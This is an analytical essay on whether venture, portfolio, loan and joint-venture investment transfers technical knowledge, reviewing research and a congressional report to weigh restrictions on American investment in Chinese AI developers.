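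Companies can therefore learn from a foreign venture industry without taking its money, and a rule that restricts investment will not stop them from learning. But in this case they mostly adopted business models. The effect was concentrated in sectors where a successful Chinese company could not simply sell its product abroad. AI developers can sell access to a model almost anywhere, so AI is less like those sectors. There was more patenting afterwards in cities that already had many companies in the sectors China led, which suggests some technical benefit, though not specifically in AI.

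### What Congress found at five American firms

*The CCP's Investors* (2024), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, contains the most detailed account of what American investors did for Chinese technology companies. Before its work on index funds, the committee investigated GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Sequoia Capital China, Walden International and Qualcomm Ventures, the investment arm of the American chip company. It obtained internal documents from all five and interviewed senior executives at several.

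The committee found that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies it considered a concern. More than $1.9 billion of this went to AI companies the committee linked to China's armed forces, surveillance or human rights abuses. About $1.4 billion of that was a single investment by Sequoia and its Chinese arm in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The committee also described four kinds of help besides money.

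| Kind of help | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Entering foreign markets | GGV's own publicity; a start-up's account of GGV's American partners making introductions in Silicon Valley; press reports that a Sequoia partner pressed US officials to let TikTok keep operating |
| Management advice | Board seats held by Walden's founder; a GGV finance course with Tsinghua University |
| Hiring | General statements by Walden and GGV |
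| Credibility and co-investors | A sentence in which Huang and colleagues report Humphery-Jenner and Suchard's finding on foreign listings |

The evidence is strongest for Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, who sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, from 2001 to 2018. Tan also wrote that he helped AMEC, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, with its strategy and team, and found it investors and customers. For part of this time he was chief executive of Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, so he could have offered technical advice that most investors could not. A Chinese description of Walden says the firm "assists in technology transfer", but the committee gives no example.

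Some of the other evidence comes from firms advertising themselves to founders, and they may have exaggerated. Carneiro, Moreira and Sheng interviewed decision-makers at two venture firms and four of their companies, and found that the investors claimed more influence over the companies' expansion abroad than the companies noticed. Walden's statements to the committee deserve more weight, because a firm under investigation had little to gain by admitting that it helped. Walden said it often helped companies with corporate strategy, "identifying talent" and finding other investors.

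The internal documents reveal more about why the firms invested than about what they did afterwards. For example, one Walden memo noted that SMIC would need to train its team, but this does not show that Walden trained anyone. The committee also had no comparison group. It selected companies partly for their links to the armed forces or to repression, so its cases cannot show how the same companies would have done with only Chinese investors.

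There is much less information about whether foreign investors helped AI companies than about how much money they invested. Neil Shen, who led Sequoia's Chinese arm, sat on ByteDance's board, and GSR had a board seat at a fingerprint recognition company, but the committee does not report what advice either gave. Much of the AI investment came from Sequoia's Chinese arm, so it is hard to tell how much of any help was American, though the American and Chinese arms shared profits, contacts and some office functions until they separated.

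*VCs Take Heat for China Deals* (Renbarger, 2024) collected the firms' public replies, which were mostly about compliance and the size of their investments. GGV said it had obeyed the law and had told the committee about inaccuracies in its account of some investments. Sequoia said it took national security seriously and that its former Chinese arm, now called HongShan, had been fully independent since the end of 2023. Sequoia had also told the committee that it entered China when American policy encouraged businesses to invest there. Qualcomm said its share of the investments in the report was below 2%. Renbarger could not reach Walden or GSR.

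The case closest to frontier AI is Moonshot, which was founded in 2023. Sequoia's Chinese arm invested $30 million in it from March of that year. The committee does not mention any advice or introductions that came with this money, but it quotes a news report that core members of the founding team had worked on Google's Gemini and Bard models and on the Chinese models Pangu and Wudao.

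## Which way knowledge flows between investor and company

Moonshot's founding team had already worked on leading models, so they may have known more about training such models than their investor did. An investor like that can learn from the company, especially with a board seat or the right to send an observer to board meetings. American officials have worried about this for years when the investor is Chinese and the start-up is American. The rules on American investment in China are based on the opposite assumption, that the company learns from the investor.

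### Foreign corporations in American start-ups

*Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) studied 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that invested in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015, to see whether the investors' home countries became more inventive in the start-ups' technologies. Economists call such an effect a reverse spillover, because the knowledge moves in the opposite direction to the money.

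Akcigit and colleagues identified when a corporation from a country first invested in a given technology. They compared the country's patenting in that technology with its patenting in another in which it had never invested but had been about equally active before then. Suppose German companies first invested in American battery start-ups in 2005, and Germans had until then patented as much in pumps as in batteries. If German battery patents then pulled ahead of pump patents, Germans may have learned something from the start-ups.

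After the first investment, a country's patents in the technology rose by 17% relative to the matched one, and its citations to patents in that technology rose by 31%. The investors' yearly chance of citing the start-ups they had funded also rose by 3.7 percentage points, nearly doubling. That last comparison has no control group, so part of the rise may reflect start-ups becoming better known.

Patents rose by 23% in technologies that draw heavily on academic research and by 11% in others. Akcigit and colleagues had expected a difference because outsiders find advanced research harder to copy without an insider's help. AI also draws heavily on academic research, but AI researchers publish so much that outsiders may need less help.

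*Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2024), a later summary of this work, warns that the results are correlations. A country that decides to catch up in batteries may fund American start-ups and hire battery engineers at home in the same year. Its patents would then rise even if the investors learned nothing. Two checks make this explanation less likely. Patenting in the two technologies had not diverged in the five years before the investment, and comparing the investing country with another country in the same technology gave similar results.

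Neither check rules out a national push that begins in the year of the investment. Patents were already about 7% higher in that year, which leaves little time to learn something, use it in an invention and apply for a patent. The gap had grown to about 22% by the fifth year, when learning is a more plausible explanation.

Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the rise was larger after Chinese investments, at 49% compared with 19% for all countries. (The 19% is the 17% above, converted more exactly.) But only 1,940 of their 38,678 observations concern China, and most of the Chinese investments were recent. The 95% confidence interval for China runs from about 19% to 86%, so the true Chinese figure could be as low as the average.

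*Research on the Reverse Technology Spillover Effect from China's CVC Overseas Investments* (2025) found a similar pattern in 840 investments by Chinese corporations in 646 foreign companies. Chinese patenting rose in the technologies that attracted the investment, and rose more when the foreign country was more advanced. More than half of the money went into computing, so the sample is closer to AI than most. But the evidence is weaker because it relies on patents granted in China. Akcigit and colleagues used only American patents, partly because patent policy in countries such as China had changed so much.

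### When American venture firms invest abroad

Those investors were operating companies, which could use what they learned. Qiu studied independent American venture funds, which cannot use such knowledge themselves. The study covers their investments in 776 companies in 28 foreign countries between 2000 and 2017. Outbound screening restricts investment in this direction, from the United States into foreign companies.

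Qiu compared the companies' patents from before the American investment with patents from the same country, narrow technology and year whose owners received no such investment. After the investment, the chance that an American would cite one of the companies' patents in a given year rose by 3.5 percentage points relative to the comparison patents, an increase of about 18% from a base of about 19%. Citations from third countries did not rise significantly, so the inventions were probably not just becoming better known everywhere.

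To test whether the funds had picked inventions that only Americans were about to need, Qiu compared American companies by how closely they were connected to the investor. Qiu left out the investor's own companies, since a fund may choose a foreign company to suit the ones it already owns. The closest remaining companies were those backed by the investor's past co-investors. Among American patents that cited foreign patents of the same kind, Qiu measured how often they cited the one whose owner had received the American money. The average across all companies started at 2.8%, and the rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more for the closest companies than for unconnected ones. Companies one step further away showed no extra rise. A general American need for the technology would not explain why the rise was so much larger among the closest companies.

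In 2005, for example, the American venture firm Alta Partners invested in Biovitrum, a Swedish drug company that patented a way of joining ring-shaped parts of molecules. Three years later an American company, Array BioPharma, cited the patent and used the method in its work on controlling blood sugar. Alta had previously invested alongside two of Array's backers. The next American citation of the patent did not come until 2014.

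Being in the same city as the investor did not make American companies cite the foreign patents more often after the deal. Past co-investment also made no difference when East Coast funds invested in West Coast companies. Qiu suggests that investors' contacts matter more across borders because knowledge has other ways to travel within the United States, such as when people change jobs.

Qiu also reports that the closest companies later produced 10% more patents than those one step further away, and 22% more in the foreign company's fields. These increases are harder to believe than the citation results. The median investor's past partners had backed about 300 American companies that held patents, and one foreign deal seems unlikely to have raised patenting by 10% across all of them. Venture firms may also expand abroad when their partners' companies are doing well for other reasons.

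If the citation results are right, a ban on American investment in Chinese AI could deprive American companies of some knowledge. The loss may be small, because leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, which Americans can study without owning shares. Of the 776 companies in Qiu's study, only 23 were in mainland China, and most were in Canada, Israel and Britain, where American investors face fewer language and political barriers.

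Qiu measured what Americans learned from the foreign companies but not what those companies learned from Americans, so knowledge could have flowed both ways, with more going to the companies. Akcigit and colleagues come slightly closer to covering both directions, finding that American start-ups patented more in technologies that attracted more foreign corporate money. But the money alone could explain the extra patents, or the technologies may have been popular with investors and inventors at the same time. A better test would follow the same deals and count citations in each direction.

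### Kateeva

Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, use the history of one American company to show why governments find foreign investment hard to judge. Researchers from MIT founded Kateeva in 2008 to build printers that manufacture OLED displays, which are used in many phones and televisions. Well-known American venture firms funded its early development. By 2013 they were losing patience, because the company needed more time and money than they had expected and software start-ups had become more attractive.

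In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million, mostly from Chinese investors. Two of the lead investors, BOE and TCL, were display manufacturers and already Kateeva's customers. Kateeva planned to list on an American stock exchange but withdrew the offering in 2018, when conditions in its industry were poor. In late 2019 it nearly ran out of cash and borrowed $15 million from a Chinese finance firm, which triggered a shift in board control to Chinese investors. Many of the original executives left. According to Paine and colleagues, important manufacturing operations and intellectual property then appeared to move towards China.

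Kateeva had the valuable technology and the investors had factories that could use it, so most of the knowledge probably flowed to the investors. Still, as customers, BOE and TCL would have learned a lot about the printers even without owning shares. Kateeva might also have closed without their money, and its engineers could then have taken their knowledge anywhere. Lenders are not always passive either, since the $15 million loan changed who controlled the company.

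### What inbound screening costs

The United States has reviewed foreign investment since 1975, when President Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Until 2018, the committee could review only deals that gave foreigners control of an American business. That year, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) extended the committee's powers to smaller stakes that bring a board seat, private technical information or a say in important decisions. Foreign investors also had to notify the committee before certain deals in 27 sensitive industries. Regulators of outbound investment also pay attention to board seats, but they worry that an American director may pass knowledge to the foreign company, whereas inbound reviewers worry about what a foreign director may learn from the American one.

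Other governments have tightened their rules. The European Union adopted a common framework in 2019, though its member states still make the decisions. In 2021, Germany extended its reviews to 20% stakes in high-technology companies, and Britain passed a law requiring investors to report deals in 17 sensitive sectors.

Paine studied FIRRMA's effects separately by comparing the 27 industries with others. Paine and colleagues report that Chinese venture firms funded 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries, and the total number of start-ups that received venture money fell by 10%. Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in those industries, so their withdrawal cannot directly explain the whole decline. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 start-ups would have raised money, 10 of them with a Chinese investor. After a 39% cut, Chinese investors would back about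 four fewer start-ups, but ten fewer would raise money in total, so the other six must have lost investors who were not Chinese.

This is partly because American venture firms that had often invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investments in American start-ups by 29% relative to their investments elsewhere. A Chinese partner had sometimes brought help that Americans could not easily replace. For example, American biotechnology start-ups with Chinese investors were 22% more likely to register drug trials in China. Start-ups that had relied on Chinese money also had more trouble raising their next round.

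Other investors also withdrew instead of replacing the Chinese money, so the substitution rate was apparently below zero. If Chinese investors reacted the same way to an American ban, Chinese start-ups could lose more than the American money. But the American investors in Paine's study were losing access to China, which a Chinese fund already has. Leading Chinese AI developers also have many more willing investors than a typical start-up.

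Paine also found some evidence that FIRRMA slowed the flow of knowledge. She compared American and Chinese biotechnology start-ups that worked on similar treatments and shared a Chinese investor. Before the law, the Chinese companies tended to make progress when their American counterparts did. Afterwards, this link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. This evidence is more useful than patent counts because it shows a change in how quickly companies developed products. However, the pandemic disrupted drug development soon after the law took effect, so FIRRMA may not explain the whole change.

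Whether such a law is worthwhile depends heavily on how dangerous the lost knowledge is. Akcigit and colleagues built a mathematical model in which foreign money lets more American start-ups survive but helps rivals catch up. When they set the security cost at 1.6% of GDP, roughly what the United States spent on developing and deploying nuclear weapons in the decades after the Second World War, the best policy was to roughly halve barriers to foreign corporate investment. When they raised the cost to 2.3%, the best policy was to increase the barriers. Nobody can measure the security cost of a particular start-up's knowledge precisely enough to choose between those two figures.

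### What decides the direction

Knowledge is more likely to flow to whichever side has more to learn. Akcigit and colleagues found that foreign corporations were more likely to invest in technologies where their country was further behind the United States. In their model, the investor gains most when it is far behind and loses interest as it catches up.

A country's lead in an industry is only a rough guide to which way knowledge flows, though. Biovitrum's method was useful to an American drug company even though the United States had a much larger drug industry than Sweden. In AI, an American developer may know more about very large training runs, while a Chinese rival with fewer chips may know more about getting good results with less computing power. An investor who understood both developers' methods could carry knowledge in either direction.

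It also matters whether the investor runs a business that can use the technology. BOE and TCL could use what they learned about Kateeva's printers in their own factories. Paine and colleagues expect knowledge to flow more strongly to corporate investors than to independent funds for this reason. They also say the exchange may be "a two-way street", because a corporation's engineers may know things that help the start-up. A venture fund has no factory or laboratory of its own, but Qiu's results suggest that other companies in its network may benefit from what it learns.

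An American venture fund that invests in a Chinese AI developer probably has little technical knowledge to share, but an American AI company that buys the same stake has engineers who could teach the developer a great deal and also learn from it. The 2024 outbound rule covers both purchases in the same way, regardless of which side knows more.

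## What listed shares, fund stakes and loans carry

Several large studies have found that listed companies invent more when institutional investors, such as pension funds, insurers and fund managers, own more of their shares. On the Treasury's theory, though, a pension fund that buys 0.1% of a Chinese AI developer on a stock exchange should transfer only money. Unlike an American AI company with a stake in the developer, the fund has no engineers who could teach the developer anything, and it probably never speaks to anyone there.

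### Shareholders who make failure safer

Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, followed 803 American listed companies from 1991 to 1999. They counted each company's patents, giving more weight to those cited often by later patents. An extra ten percentage points of institutional ownership went with about 7% more of these weighted patents, for example 188 instead of 176. Research spending rose by less, so most of the increase seems to have come from companies getting more out of the research they were already paying for.

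Institutions might simply push lazy managers to work harder. Aghion and colleagues think they mainly make it safer for managers to take risks. A good research project can fail through bad luck, and a chief executive who expects to lose the job over it may prefer not to try. A shareholder who has studied the company can tell bad luck from bad management, and can support a good manager after a failure. In their mathematical model, a shareholder takes this trouble only if:

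Shareholder's stake × expected gain from replacing a bad manager > cost of finding out

Suppose a shareholder must spend $2 million to investigate, and the expected gain to all shareholders is $100 million. An owner of 5% will investigate because its share of the gain is $5 million, but an owner of 1% won't because its share is only $1 million. The Treasury makes a similar argument about an owner's "opportunity and incentive" to help, but in this example the shareholder has to understand only the manager, not the technology.

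Data on about 250 large companies support this explanation. A fall in profits equal to 5% of assets raised the chief executive's chance of dismissal by about six percentage points where institutions owned less than a quarter of the shares, but by only about one point where they owned more. The link between institutional ownership and patents was also stronger in more competitive industries. That fits the model, in which competition makes even a good manager's projects more likely to fail. If institutions mainly disciplined lazy managers, they should matter less there, because competition already forces managers to work hard.

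Patient shareholders could also suit an AI developer, because its experiments often fail. They matter less at companies such as Anthropic, where ordinary shareholders cannot remove the chief executive.

Aghion and colleagues also compared institutions by how they invest.

| Kind of institution | Average share of a company | Change in weighted patents per extra ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Widely diversified, seldom trades (much like an index fund) | 25% | +1% (not significant) |
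| Concentrated, seldom trades | 10% | +13% |
| Widely diversified, trades often | 8% | +17% |

They suggest that a shareholder needs either a strong voice or a credible threat to sell, and that index-like holders have neither. This supports the American exception for index funds. The broader exception for listed shares is harder to justify, because shareholding by frequent traders was linked to patents at least as strongly as shareholding by committed owners, and many of these traders may never have met the managers.

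### Foreign shareholders

Those companies were American, and so were most of their shareholders. Luong, Moshirian and colleagues (2017), in *How Do Foreign Institutional Investors Enhance Firm Innovation?*, studied listed companies in 26 other economies between 2000 and 2010. Foreign institutional ownership was zero at the 25th percentile of their observations and about 5.6% at the 75th. That difference in ownership was associated with 5.6% more patents in the following year and 7.8% more citations per patent.

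Because foreign investors may pick inventive companies, Luong and colleagues studied the effects of an American tax cut. In 2003 the top US tax rate fell from 38.6% to 15% on dividends from American companies and from companies in countries with a US tax treaty. Companies in Hong Kong, Singapore, Taiwan and Brazil did not qualify. Luong and colleagues compared 456 dividend-paying companies in treaty countries with 228 elsewhere. American institutions' ownership of the treaty-country companies rose by 1.1 percentage points more than their ownership of the others. The treaty-country companies' patents also rose by 9% more, and their citations per patent by about 12% more. Companies that paid no dividends, and so gained nothing from the tax cut, showed no such difference.

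The effect is suspiciously large. Each extra percentage point of foreign ownership was associated with about 1% more patents in the ordinary comparison, but about 8% more after the tax cut. Either the ordinary comparison badly understates foreign shareholders' effect on patenting, or the tax cut also helped companies in another way. Luong and colleagues concede that the tax cut may have made it cheaper for inventive companies to raise money from shareholders, in which case some of the extra patents would be due to that funding. They caution readers against generalising too freely from their results.

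The study looked for signs of three mechanisms, including the protection from failure that Aghion and colleagues proposed. Each point of lost profitability raised the chance of a new chief executive by 1.1 percentage points in companies without foreign institutional owners, but by about half as much in companies where such owners held 5.6%. The sample was small, with 167 changes of chief executive.

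Another mechanism is monitoring, in which shareholders keep managers from neglecting difficult long-term projects. The link between shareholding and patents was statistically significant for investors who held their shares for more than a year, but not for short-term investors. However, the two estimates were fairly close, at 0.8% and 0.5% per point, so this is weak evidence that the groups behave differently. The last mechanism is the spread of knowledge from the investor's country. Most of the effect came from investors based in highly inventive countries, as one would expect if they brought some of their country's knowledge with them.

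Bena, Ferreira and colleagues (2017), in *Are foreign investors locusts?*, drew similar conclusions from listed companies in 30 countries over nearly the same years. More foreign institutional ownership led to more investment, research spending, employment and patents, according to a summary of the same title by Matos, one of the four researchers. He attributes this to foreign institutions' monitoring of managers. Domestic institutions often have business ties with the companies they invest in, which makes them reluctant to challenge managers. Luong and colleagues point out, for example, that Japanese life insurers sell policies to the employees of companies whose shares they hold.

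If that is right, a foreign shareholder's main advantage is independence, and a domestic fund without such ties could do the same job. A government that forced foreign funds to sell would slow a company only if no independent domestic fund replaced them.

### Whether shareholders spread technical knowledge

In *When Capital Crosses Borders, So Does Knowledge*, Liu, Michaely and colleagues (2026) tested the knowledge mechanism more directly, using data on 18,380 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2019. For each company, they compared the share owned by institutions from a given country with the number of that country's patents the company cited. They wanted to see whether, for example, a German company cited more South Korean patents after South Korean funds bought more of its shares.

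Companies cited a country's patents slightly more when investors from that country owned more of their shares. An extra 1.8 percentage points of ownership went with 7.6% more citations, an average rise from 3.05 to 3.28 a year, or about one extra citation every four years. The result held when Liu and colleagues compared investors from different countries in the same company in the same year, so it does not come from growing companies attracting more shareholders and citing more of everything. They also found that after the 2003 tax cut, companies in treaty countries cited American patents about 11% more relative to other foreign patents.

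The link came from investors with long holding periods and those with inventive companies in their portfolios, and not from short-term investors. This again suggests that some holders of listed shares are less passive than others.

Liu and colleagues say less about how a fund manager would pass on knowledge of a patent. One of their examples is an annual technology conference that Goldman Sachs organises for investors and executives. Companies can attend such events even if the organiser owns none of their shares, so they could learn the same things without a foreign shareholder.

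The extra citations may not reflect learning. Matos reports that foreign ownership makes companies more international. A company that starts selling in the United States will probably apply for more American patents. American examiners add some citations themselves, and they may be more likely to cite earlier American inventions.

The evidence for China is weak. Each extra percentage point of American ownership was associated with 1.6% more citations of American patents at South Korean companies and 1.3% more at Japanese ones, but only 0.4% more at Chinese companies, a result that barely passes the loosest usual test of statistical significance. More British ownership of Chinese companies made no detectable difference. Chinese companies with more German or Japanese institutional ownership cited fewer patents from the owners' country. Liu and colleagues suggest that foreign institutions play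 a limited role in China. It's hard to see how a German shareholder could make a company know less about German technology, so the negative results also suggest that ownership and citations can be correlated without ownership affecting citations.

Companies also cited more patents from countries where their domestic shareholders had invested. A Chinese fund that owns shares in American technology companies might therefore bring some of the same knowledge to China, and American limits on investment in China would not affect the fund.

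### Joining an index and opening China's markets

Index funds are the most passive shareholders. In June 2018 MSCI added 226 mainland Chinese companies to its emerging markets index. They included the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai and the video game developer Perfect World, according to Caixin Global's *MSCI Milestone* (2018). Funds that copy the index had to buy shares in both because they had been added, so these funds are unlikely to have much advice for either company.

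Economists like to study these additions because they change who owns a company for reasons that have little to do with its research. Aghion and colleagues found that institutions owned about nine percentage points more of companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, than of comparable companies outside it, and that this extra ownership increased patenting. Bena and colleagues found the same for additions to MSCI's indexes. Matos takes this as evidence that passive investors can be active owners, citing as an example a 2015 letter in which Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, urged chief executives to think of their long-term owners.

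But Aghion and colleagues found no link between index-like holders and patents. The most likely explanation for the two results is that joining an index also attracts managers who choose their own shares. Clients often judge these managers against the index, so they have a reason to own the shares in it, and they may pay more attention to the company than an index fund does.

Joining an index may also help a company through its share price. In *Do Foreign Investors Improve Market Efficiency?*, Kacperczyk, Sundaresan and Wang also used additions to MSCI's indexes. They found that foreign ownership made share prices more informative and lowered companies' cost of equity, the return that shareholders require. Better trading did more than better management to make prices more informative. This is some evidence for the indirect benefit that people who want to restrict passive investment rely on.

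The effect on technical knowledge looks tiny. In the study by Liu and colleagues, joining an MSCI index raised institutional ownership from a given foreign country by only 0.033 percentage points on average. Their highest estimate for the whole sample is that each point of such ownership increases citations of the country's patents by about 18%. Multiplying the two gives:

0.033 × 18% ≈ 0.6% more citations

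China opened its stock markets to foreigners by first licensing selected institutions to buy mainland shares, then linking Hong Kong's exchange to Shanghai's in 2014 and to Shenzhen's in 2016. *Do foreign institutional investors enhance firm innovation in China?* (2018) examined the licensing scheme and concluded that foreign institutions made Chinese companies more innovative. Liu and colleagues found little sign of knowledge reaching China, but both findings can be true. A shareholder who protects a good manager may help a company invent more without teaching it anything about foreign inventions.

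The benefit may also reach companies that foreigners do not own. *Foreign institutional ownership externalities and supplier innovation* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a company's suppliers became more innovative when foreign institutions owned more of the company. If the same happened in AI, foreign shareholders in a large internet company might indirectly help the developer that sells models to it.

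None of these studies covers a frontier AI developer. Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed for less than a year, too short for this kind of test. The American companies that Aghion and colleagues studied had a median of 3,700 employees, and salaried managers ran many of them. Such managers need more encouragement to take risks than a founder who already wants to spend everything on research.

### What a limited partner can see and do

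A limited partner helps pay for the fund manager's advice to the fund's companies but can add little advice of its own. It promises a sum, pays in instalments when the manager asks, and typically receives quarterly accounts, a list of the companies with their estimated values, and an invitation to an annual meeting. In many countries, a limited partner that takes part in running the fund risks becoming liable for its debts.

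It has less reason to help a start-up than the manager does, too. Suppose a university provides $20 million of a $200 million fund, and the fund owns 20% of a start-up. Advice that adds $10 million to the start-up's value adds $2 million to the fund's. If the manager keeps a fifth of the profit, or $400,000, the university gets a tenth of the rest:

($2,000,000 − $400,000) × 10% = $160,000

That might be worth a phone call, but the university may not know whom to ring.

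A fund stake can be less passive when the investor sits on the fund's advisory committee, as large limited partners often do. The committee usually deals with conflicts of interest, such as a proposed sale of a company from one of the manager's funds to another, and sometimes with how the manager values its holdings. Members may learn more about a particular start-up than other limited partners do, but they seldom need to meet its founders.

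Co-investment makes a bigger difference to a limited partner's access. In a co-investment, the fund's manager invites the limited partner to buy shares in one of the fund's companies directly, alongside the fund. A sovereign wealth fund that puts $50 million into a venture fund has only a distant financial claim on the fund's start-ups. If it also puts $50 million directly into one of them, it may receive that company's own reports, send an observer to board meetings, or get to know the founders.

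Even without such rights, a large limited partner can often get a meeting with a start-up, because the fund manager will want the partner's money for the next fund and so has good reason to introduce them. If the limited partner is an operating company, it may want to see the technology, and knowledge is then more likely to leave the start-up than to enter it. A rule that covers only contractual rights will miss this kind of contact.

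Some research exists on the ties between start-ups and the limited partners of their venture capital funds, but it is mostly about finance. *Interfirm Ties Between Ventures and Limited Partners of Venture Capital Funds*, for example, is about how these ties affect performance in financial markets. Whether they help a start-up build better technology is apparently still an open question.

### What lenders want to know

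Nobody seems to have measured whether loans transfer technical knowledge, so the best guide is what lenders stand to gain. A bank that lends $20 million at 12% earns $2.4 million a year whether the borrower's value doubles or grows tenfold, but may lose most of the $20 million if the borrower fails. The bank therefore has a strong reason to watch the borrower's cash and little reason to help the borrower make a breakthrough.

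In a loan agreement, the borrower makes promises, called covenants, which might require it to send monthly accounts, keep a minimum amount of cash, or ask permission before it borrows more or sells its patents. Covenants give the lender information and sometimes a veto, mostly over financial decisions. They can also slow a developer down. Shareholders might be willing to risk the company's last $30 million on a promising training run, but a covenant on minimum cash could forbid it. A lender of this kind is less tolerant of failure than the institutional shareholders Aghion and colleagues describe.

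Venture debt is lending to start-ups that have venture investors but often no profits. The lender relies heavily on those investors to put in more money later, so venture debt usually adds to venture capital rather than replacing it. Many lenders also ask for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose a lender gets warrants on 0.5% of a company worth $100 million. If the company's value rises to $500 million and it issues no new shares, the warrants are worth about $2 million (0.5% × $400 million). Warrants therefore give the lender a small interest in the company's success. A lender that works with many start-ups may also introduce a borrower to customers or investors, as a venture firm does.

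Convertible debt can involve close contact between investor and company, or none. An early investor may lend to a start-up, with the loan to convert into shares later, because nobody yet knows what the shares are worth. That investor may advise the founders from the first day. A hedge fund may buy a listed company's convertible bonds, bet against the company's shares to limit its risk, and never contact the managers. The American rule roughly follows this difference, since it covers convertible debt in private companies but exempts bonds that convert into listed shares.

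A lender can also become much more active when a borrower gets into trouble, as Kateeva's did.

### Loans that pay for data centres abroad

An AI developer can benefit from a loan without being the borrower. Suppose a company in Malaysia builds a data centre and leases it to a Chinese developer. The building and chips cost $1 billion. The owner puts in $200 million, and foreign banks lend the other $800 million for five years at 8%. The owner pays the banks about $200 million a year in principal and interest. If electricity, staff and the owner's profit add $100 million, the developer pays about $300 million a year in rent.

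The developer can use $1 billion of equipment while paying less than a third of that in the first year, but it will have paid $1.5 billion after five years. Having the chips sooner may be worth the extra cost to a company racing to release its next model.

The banks will want to know whether the developer can keep paying, whether it can break the lease, and what the chips would sell for if it did. They do not need to know how to train a model, and they will probably never discuss it with the developer. Their money provides computing power, but they pass on almost no know-how. The data centre's operator needs technical skill, because keeping thousands of chips working together is difficult. The developer's engineers may learn something from the operator, but they would do so as its customers.

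Investment statistics can easily miss such an arrangement because the banks have lent to a Malaysian company and the Chinese developer is only its tenant. A database of start-up funding rounds, like the one CSET used to count American investments in Chinese AI, would have no record of the arrangement.

A developer can also raise the money itself and then rent computing power. In July 2026, for example, MiniMax sought $2 billion in a cross-border sale of securities open to large American institutions. At the rent in the example above, that sum would pay for the Malaysian data centre for more than six years.

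If one country stopped its banks from financing data centres for Chinese developers, banks elsewhere could probably take over much of the lending, because many banks can lend against a good lease. The American chip rule of November 2026 is harder to avoid, because few companies can supply the most advanced chips and the rule applies wherever the money comes from.

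## What joint ventures, corporate laboratories and strategic stakes carry

A company that opens a laboratory abroad, or runs a factory with a local partner, has to teach the people who work there, whereas a bank can finance a data centre without meeting the developer that rents it. The company sends engineers to train staff, installs equipment, and hands over designs, code and written procedures. Staff learn the rest by working beside someone who has done the job before, and can later take what they know to another employer.

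An operating company can also buy a strategic stake in another company, as the chip equipment maker ASML did with the French AI developer Mistral. The shares alone transfer no know-how, but such a deal may also include engineers, chips or cloud services.

### China's joint ventures

A joint venture involves a foreign investor, a local partner, and the new company they own together. The investor shares technology with the new company because it wants that company to succeed. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2019) point out in *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* that the investor has little reason to share technology with the partner, which could become a competitor. The partner may still learn by watching, or by copying without permission. China relied on this kind of learning for decades by requiring foreign companies in many industries to take a Chinese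 partner.

*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) used records of Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007 to test whether the Chinese partners in joint ventures learned anything. Foreign investors chose partners that were already larger, more productive and more inventive than other firms, so Jiang and colleagues measured how each partner changed after the venture began and subtracted the change at Chinese firms that never had a joint venture.

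The partners' productivity, meaning their output from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials, rose by 7.3% relative to the other firms. The estimate is 15% with a method that better handles ventures starting in different years. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the ventures caused the difference. Patent applications rose by about 5%, but partners averaged fewer than one application every two years, so the rise amounted to few extra applications.

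There is only weak evidence that investors from more advanced countries have more to teach. The productivity gain appeared larger when the foreign investor was American (about 13%) or British (more than 30%), but Jiang and colleagues tested 27 places of origin for both productivity and patents, and reported the four results that passed a fairly loose test of significance. About five of the 54 would be expected to pass by chance.

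Other Chinese firms seem to have learned from the ventures too. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, each extra percentage point in joint ventures' share of an industry's sales was associated with about 0.9% higher productivity at other firms in the industry, compared with about 1.5% afterwards. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for about 5% of the growth in average productivity over the whole period. Foreign investors may have entered industries that were about to improve anyway, although allowing for tariff cuts and privatisation changed the results little.

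Surprisingly, the effect grew as China dropped many of its joint venture requirements. Jiang and colleagues suggest that WTO membership made Chinese policy more predictable, so foreign companies were more willing to bring their best technology. By 2012 wholly foreign-owned businesses received 77% of direct investment in China, up from 36% in 1997. A foreign company without a local partner can guard its technology more closely, but it may also bring more of it. An earlier version of the study found that wholly foreign-owned businesses and joint ventures spread about equal amounts of knowledge to other firms.

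### Car makers

Productivity can rise for many reasons, so a gain does not show what a partner learned. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, instead studied product quality, using owners' ratings of nearly every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014. The ratings covered faults and satisfaction with features such as the engine, seats and fuel economy. China required foreign car makers to form joint ventures and capped their stake in them at 50%. Many of the Chinese partners later launched their own brands.

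They checked whether a partner's own cars had the same strengths as the joint venture's cars. BMW's venture with the Chinese company Brilliance, for example, made cars with strong engines. If Brilliance learned from the venture, its own cars should have had better engines than their overall quality would suggest. Comparing strengths within each car model means the result does not depend on whether BMW picked a good partner.

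When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on a feature, the Chinese partner's own cars of the same type scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese makers' cars. This resemblance was about a sixth as strong as that between two cars made by the same joint venture.

The result is unlikely to come from partners choosing each other for strengths they already shared. It comes entirely from ventures formed before 2000, when most of the Chinese partners had hardly made passenger cars and had few strengths to match. Bai and colleagues also found no sign that the partners were simply aiming at the same customers.

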